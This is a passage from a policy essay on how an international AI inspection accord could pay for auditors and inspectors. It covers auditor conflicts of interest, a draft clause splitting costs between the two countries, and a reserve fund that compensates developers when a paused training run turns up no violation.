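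The company chooses and hires the auditor that the accord describes as independent. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may approve companies without proper scrutiny when they compete for those companies' contracts, and say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Evaluators of AI models already depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, so they may soften a finding without anyone asking them to. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing financial ties and standardizing contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor.

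Six companies will also be hiring from a very small field of assessors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, but it is part of a government. General accounting and security firms could fill the gap quickly, though probably with people who have never examined a training run.

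Insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy could also fund auditors. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one of these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The results are still a good reason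 for an inspection agreement to take both the choice of inspector and the payment away from the developer.

The accord could still help an inspectorate. If the auditors build good archives and test procedures, inspectors will have something to check against. But neither government should accept a company-paid audit of the other country's developers as a substitute for its own inspection.

### A draft cost clause

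Each of these models suits some of the costs and not others, so the clause should divide them:

> The parties pay equal shares of the inspectorate's budget, which covers inspectors, instruments and re-runs. If they do not agree on a new budget, the last one continues, adjusted for inflation and for the number of covered runs. Either party may levy developers to recover its share. The host provides lodging and local transport. The developer pays for its own staff time and record-keeping. If a re-run does not match the declared record, the host pays for any further re-runs needed to explain the difference.

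Splitting the cost equally is easier to defend between two rivals than splitting it by number of runs, because equal payment supports an equal say. The country with fewer large developers will object that it is subsidising the inspection of its competitor, but it also gets more from the arrangement, since more of the runs that worry it are in the other country.

If the funding arrangement fails, the inspectorate will probably skip work to stay within its budget. It should publish how many planned visits and re-runs it cancels for lack of money. If cancellations and the number of covered training runs both rise, the parties are weakening the agreement without amending it.

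### A pause that finds nothing

Nuclear safeguards offer little guidance on who should pay for a paused run because they avoid interrupting plants. IAEA inspectors must not hamper or delay a plant's operation, and under the agency's older safeguards system, a request to stop a plant required an explicit decision by the Board. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause a run that shows worrying behaviour, but the relevant article contains no rule on who bears the cost.

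At $4.8 million a day, a single pause could cost more than the inspection team's yearly pay. If the inspectorate had to compensate developers from its ordinary budget, it would hesitate to order even a well-founded pause. If developers bore the whole loss, a rival government could hurt them without paying anything. Making the requesting government pay wouldn't deter one that mainly wanted the delay. Sixty days of pauses on the reference cluster would cost $288 million, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every three days in the third quarter of 2026. The agreement therefore has to prevent abuse mainly by limiting the power to order pauses.

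Where a pause does happen and finds nothing, a separate fund should share the loss:

When a training run is paused and inspectors find no violation, a reserve fund pays the developer 80% of the average rental price for each chip-hour left idle. The parties contribute equally to the fund and keep it separate from the inspectorate's budget. The fund pays nothing for chips that the developer could have used for other permitted work, or for a pause caused by refused access or a missing record. If the standing panel finds that a party requested a pause in bad faith, that party repays the fund.

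At 80%, the developer receives about $3.8 million for a one-day pause of the reference run. Full payment might tempt a developer with a failing run to provoke a pause for the money. The exception for other work also matters, because a cluster that can't train may still be able to serve customers, which would make the real loss much smaller than $4.8 million.

The fund wouldn't cover the commercial value of a delayed release. That loss could be far larger than the rent, but only the developer claiming the money could estimate it. A developer could reasonably call this unfair, but it already accepts unplanned stops from hardware faults, and a short pause is a small burden in return for permission to run a cluster that the other government regards as a threat.

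Congress may balk at compensating a Chinese company, and Beijing at compensating an American one. Each government could instead compensate its own developers and settle the difference with the other once a year. If Chinese sites like the reference cluster lost ten days to pauses in which inspectors found nothing, and American sites lost none, the United States would owe China about $19 million.
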